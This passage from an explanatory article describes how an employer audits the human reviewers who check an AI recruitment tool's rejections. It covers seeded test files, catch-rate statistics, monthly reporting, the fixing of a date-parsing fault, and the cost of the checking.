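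### Checking the reviewers

A second reviewer reviews the ten switches and one in ten of the other cases, chosen at random, about 31 files a month. As in a forensic laboratory, the second reviewer doesn't see the first one's answer. The random sample includes the same proportion of acceptances as of changes, so correcting the tool doesn't attract more scrutiny than agreeing with it from the start. Once the employer has enough pairs of answers, it can use them to calculate Cohen's kappa.

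Two reviewers can agree on a wrong answer, so the employer also tests for accuracy. Every three months, each reviewer gets 20 files with deliberate errors and 20 with outputs known to be correct, mixed into the normal queue. The files are altered copies of old applications with new names, and the system removes them before any email goes out. Reviewers know they are tested but not which files are tests.

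Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of the 20 errors. The catch rate is 70%, but with so few files the 95% interval runs from roughly 46% to 88%. A colleague who caught 17 may be no better. If the three reviewers together catch 42 of 60 different errors, the interval for the team narrows to roughly 57% to 81%. The employer should therefore be cautious about ranking individuals on one test, though it should talk to a reviewer who catches only 3 of the 20.

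The catch rate also affects how to interpret the random sample. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, finding none in 300 cases puts the upper limit for the tool's error rate at about 1.4%, not 1%. If they catch only 46%, the limit is about 2.2%. Missed errors also make the rule for stopping the tool less reliable. At a true error rate of 4%, the rule would trigger about three times in four with a 70% catch rate, instead of 96% of the time if reviewers caught every error.

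The choice of planted errors also affects the result. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, so a test made up mostly of large errors would overstate how well reviewers perform.

Some test files should leave something out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. Seven errors were missed by every system, all of them omissions. People may miss different things, but a certificate missing from the tool's summary does seem easier to overlook than a wrong date in it.

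The employer repeats the tests because reviewers change as they get used to a tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. A reviewer may grow complacent, start to ignore warnings or learn when the tool is trustworthy, and a test in the first week can't show which will happen.

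The ICO also suggests an exercise it calls mystery shopping, in which reviewers who disagree with the AI receive deliberately misleading information. It gives no example, but an employer might tell a reviewer that the tool is 98% sure of a rejection that is plainly wrong, and see whether the reviewer still disagrees. Ordinary seeded errors don't test this, but frequent use of the exercise could teach reviewers to distrust accurate information.

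There may be a legal reason for this testing. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London councils, argues that UK data protection law suggests an active duty to train reviewers and assess the quality of their work. It says a flawed review might technically satisfy the right to human intervention but would be unlikely to satisfy the broader duty of accountability.

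### The monthly report

According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the ICO expects organisations that automate recruitment decisions to test regularly and review bias every month. The employer's report to senior managers is also monthly.

The procedure keeps the random cases separate from those with a warning sign. In March, reviewers find 2 errors in the 100 random rejections and 16 in the 80 with a warning sign. The random sample suggests that about 2% of all rejections are wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 7%. Combining the two groups would give 18 errors in 180 cases, or 10%, which doesn't measure the tool's overall error rate or the reviewers' performance.

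The report also gives the switch fraction, the latest catch rate, the override rate by score and by applicant group, and any escalated problems still open. Managers have to write down what they decided about each open problem. Otherwise, reviewers could report the same fault every month and managers could note it without deciding what to do.

### One fault, from a note to a correction

Reviewer B's note about "since 2019" is one of the first entries in the log, because the procedure started in March, when the tool had already been running for six months. By March 20, two other reviewers have recorded similar mistakes under "Work history misread". The procedure requires an investigation after three entries with the same cause.

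The system owner finds that the tool counts a current job as zero months if the applicant writes "since" and a year instead of an end date. A search of the 9,000 rejections from the previous six months turns up 270 CVs written this way. Reviewers spend 54 hours reading all of them and conclude that 108 of the applicants met every requirement.

That is 18 people a month among 1,500 rejections. About two in three random samples of 100 would contain at most one of them, so the random sample alone could easily have missed the pattern. But many of these applicants had scored just below 60, where the warning sign directed reviewers to look.

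While the supplier works on a fix, a person decides every case in which the tool finds no end date for the latest job. This affects about 45 rejections a month and takes nine hours. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how long such an alternative will replace the system. The employer has set a limit of 20 working days, after which senior managers must decide whether to keep using the tool.

A fault that affected everybody would be much harder to cover. Reading all 1,500 rejections would take 300 hours a month, so the plan for a complete stop includes later closing dates and temporary staff. Reviewers must also be able to judge applications without the tool. Wang and Baiocchi use the term "skilling effect" for the change in people's performance when they lose an algorithm they are used to, and this effect may be negative. The first judgements give reviewers regular practice at working unaided.

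The supplier changes the tool so that it treats a job with no end date as current. This could create the opposite error, because some applicants forget to give an end date for a job they have left. Before automatic rejections resume for these CVs, the employer runs the new version on the 270 old files and several hundred others. Reviewers read every application whose result changes. The employer also adds the "since 2019" mistake to its test files in case a later version brings it back.

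The employer invites each of the 108 people whose vacancy is still open to an interview. It writes to the others to explain the mistake and offer them an interview for the next similar job. That offer is a poor substitute for the job they applied for, which is a reason to look for faults before the emails go out. The employer also checks whether the mistake mainly affected one group, such as applicants who learned English as a second language, because it could then be a discrimination problem as well as a technical one.

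Having a person read each file is slower than running the corrected tool on the old applications and accepting the new scores, but it is the safer choice for anyone who has asked for a review. Shoosmiths points out that it is unsettled whether rerunning an automated process with inputs a person has checked satisfies the right to human intervention. Reading the files may also find other errors in the same applications.

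### What the procedure costs

The monthly work adds up to about 63 hours, or 21 for each reviewer:

| Task | Files | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Random rejections** | 100 | 20 |
| **Rejections with a warning sign** | 80 | 16 |
| **Passed applications** | 40 | 8 |
| **Second reviews** | 31 | 6 |
| **Test files, averaged over three months** | 40 | 8 |
| **Reports and meetings** | | 5 |

The random sample doesn't have to grow with the number of applicants. If applications doubled, the employer would have about 80 more cases with warning signs, but 100 random rejections would still give about the same precision.

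Whether the time is well spent depends on how much harm a missed error does, and to whom. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through an example in which checking a nine-line financial brief takes 27 minutes and an undetected error leads to 10 hours of lost time. Checking every line then saves time overall if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contain an error. In March, the invented reviewers spent 10 hours per error found on random cases and one hour per error found on cases with a warning sign. Since most of the harm from a missed error falls on the applicant, an employer that counted only its own losses would check too little.

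A shorter check might catch many of the errors. In the same work, an AI reviewer caught 32% of faulty drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Human reviewers may not follow that pattern, but the employer could find out by giving them test files and a shorter checklist.

A busy reviewer may also tick all four boxes without looking. Seeded errors help detect this, because each one should make a particular checklist answer "no". If a reviewer ticks "yes" for matching dates on five files with wrong dates, the ticks aren't evidence that the reviewer checked them. If the whole team does this, the question is probably badly worded or the caseload is too heavy.

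Monitoring may distort the reviewers' behaviour in other ways. Reviewers who know that the system times each check can leave a CV open without reading it, and those who know that every switch gets a second review may stick to a wrong first judgement. If the tool was right in all ten of March's switches, reviewers who refused to switch would have made ten mistakes to keep their records clean. The employer can reduce this risk by reporting switches for the whole team and telling reviewers that changing their minds for a stated reason is part of the job. Some risk will remain because reviewers will still know they are being monitored.

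Finally, the ICO warns that reviewers' mistakes may introduce new errors into an AI system. Each of the invented reviewers handles about 73 ordinary files a month. If one of them wrongly turns down applicants with career gaps, and the supplier trains the tool on those decisions, the tool may start to mark down any of the 2,000 applicants who have them.

The employer therefore sends the supplier only corrections on which two reviewers agreed independently. The log records the reviewer and the tool version, so if a reviewer proves unreliable, the employer can recheck that person's cases and withdraw the corrections, as the ICO recommends for a "rogue" reviewer. Two recruiters with the same prejudice about career gaps would still confirm each other's corrections. The ICO also wants providers and deployers to keep separate review processes, which gives the supplier's reviewers a chance to notice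 when the employer's corrections are making the tool worse.
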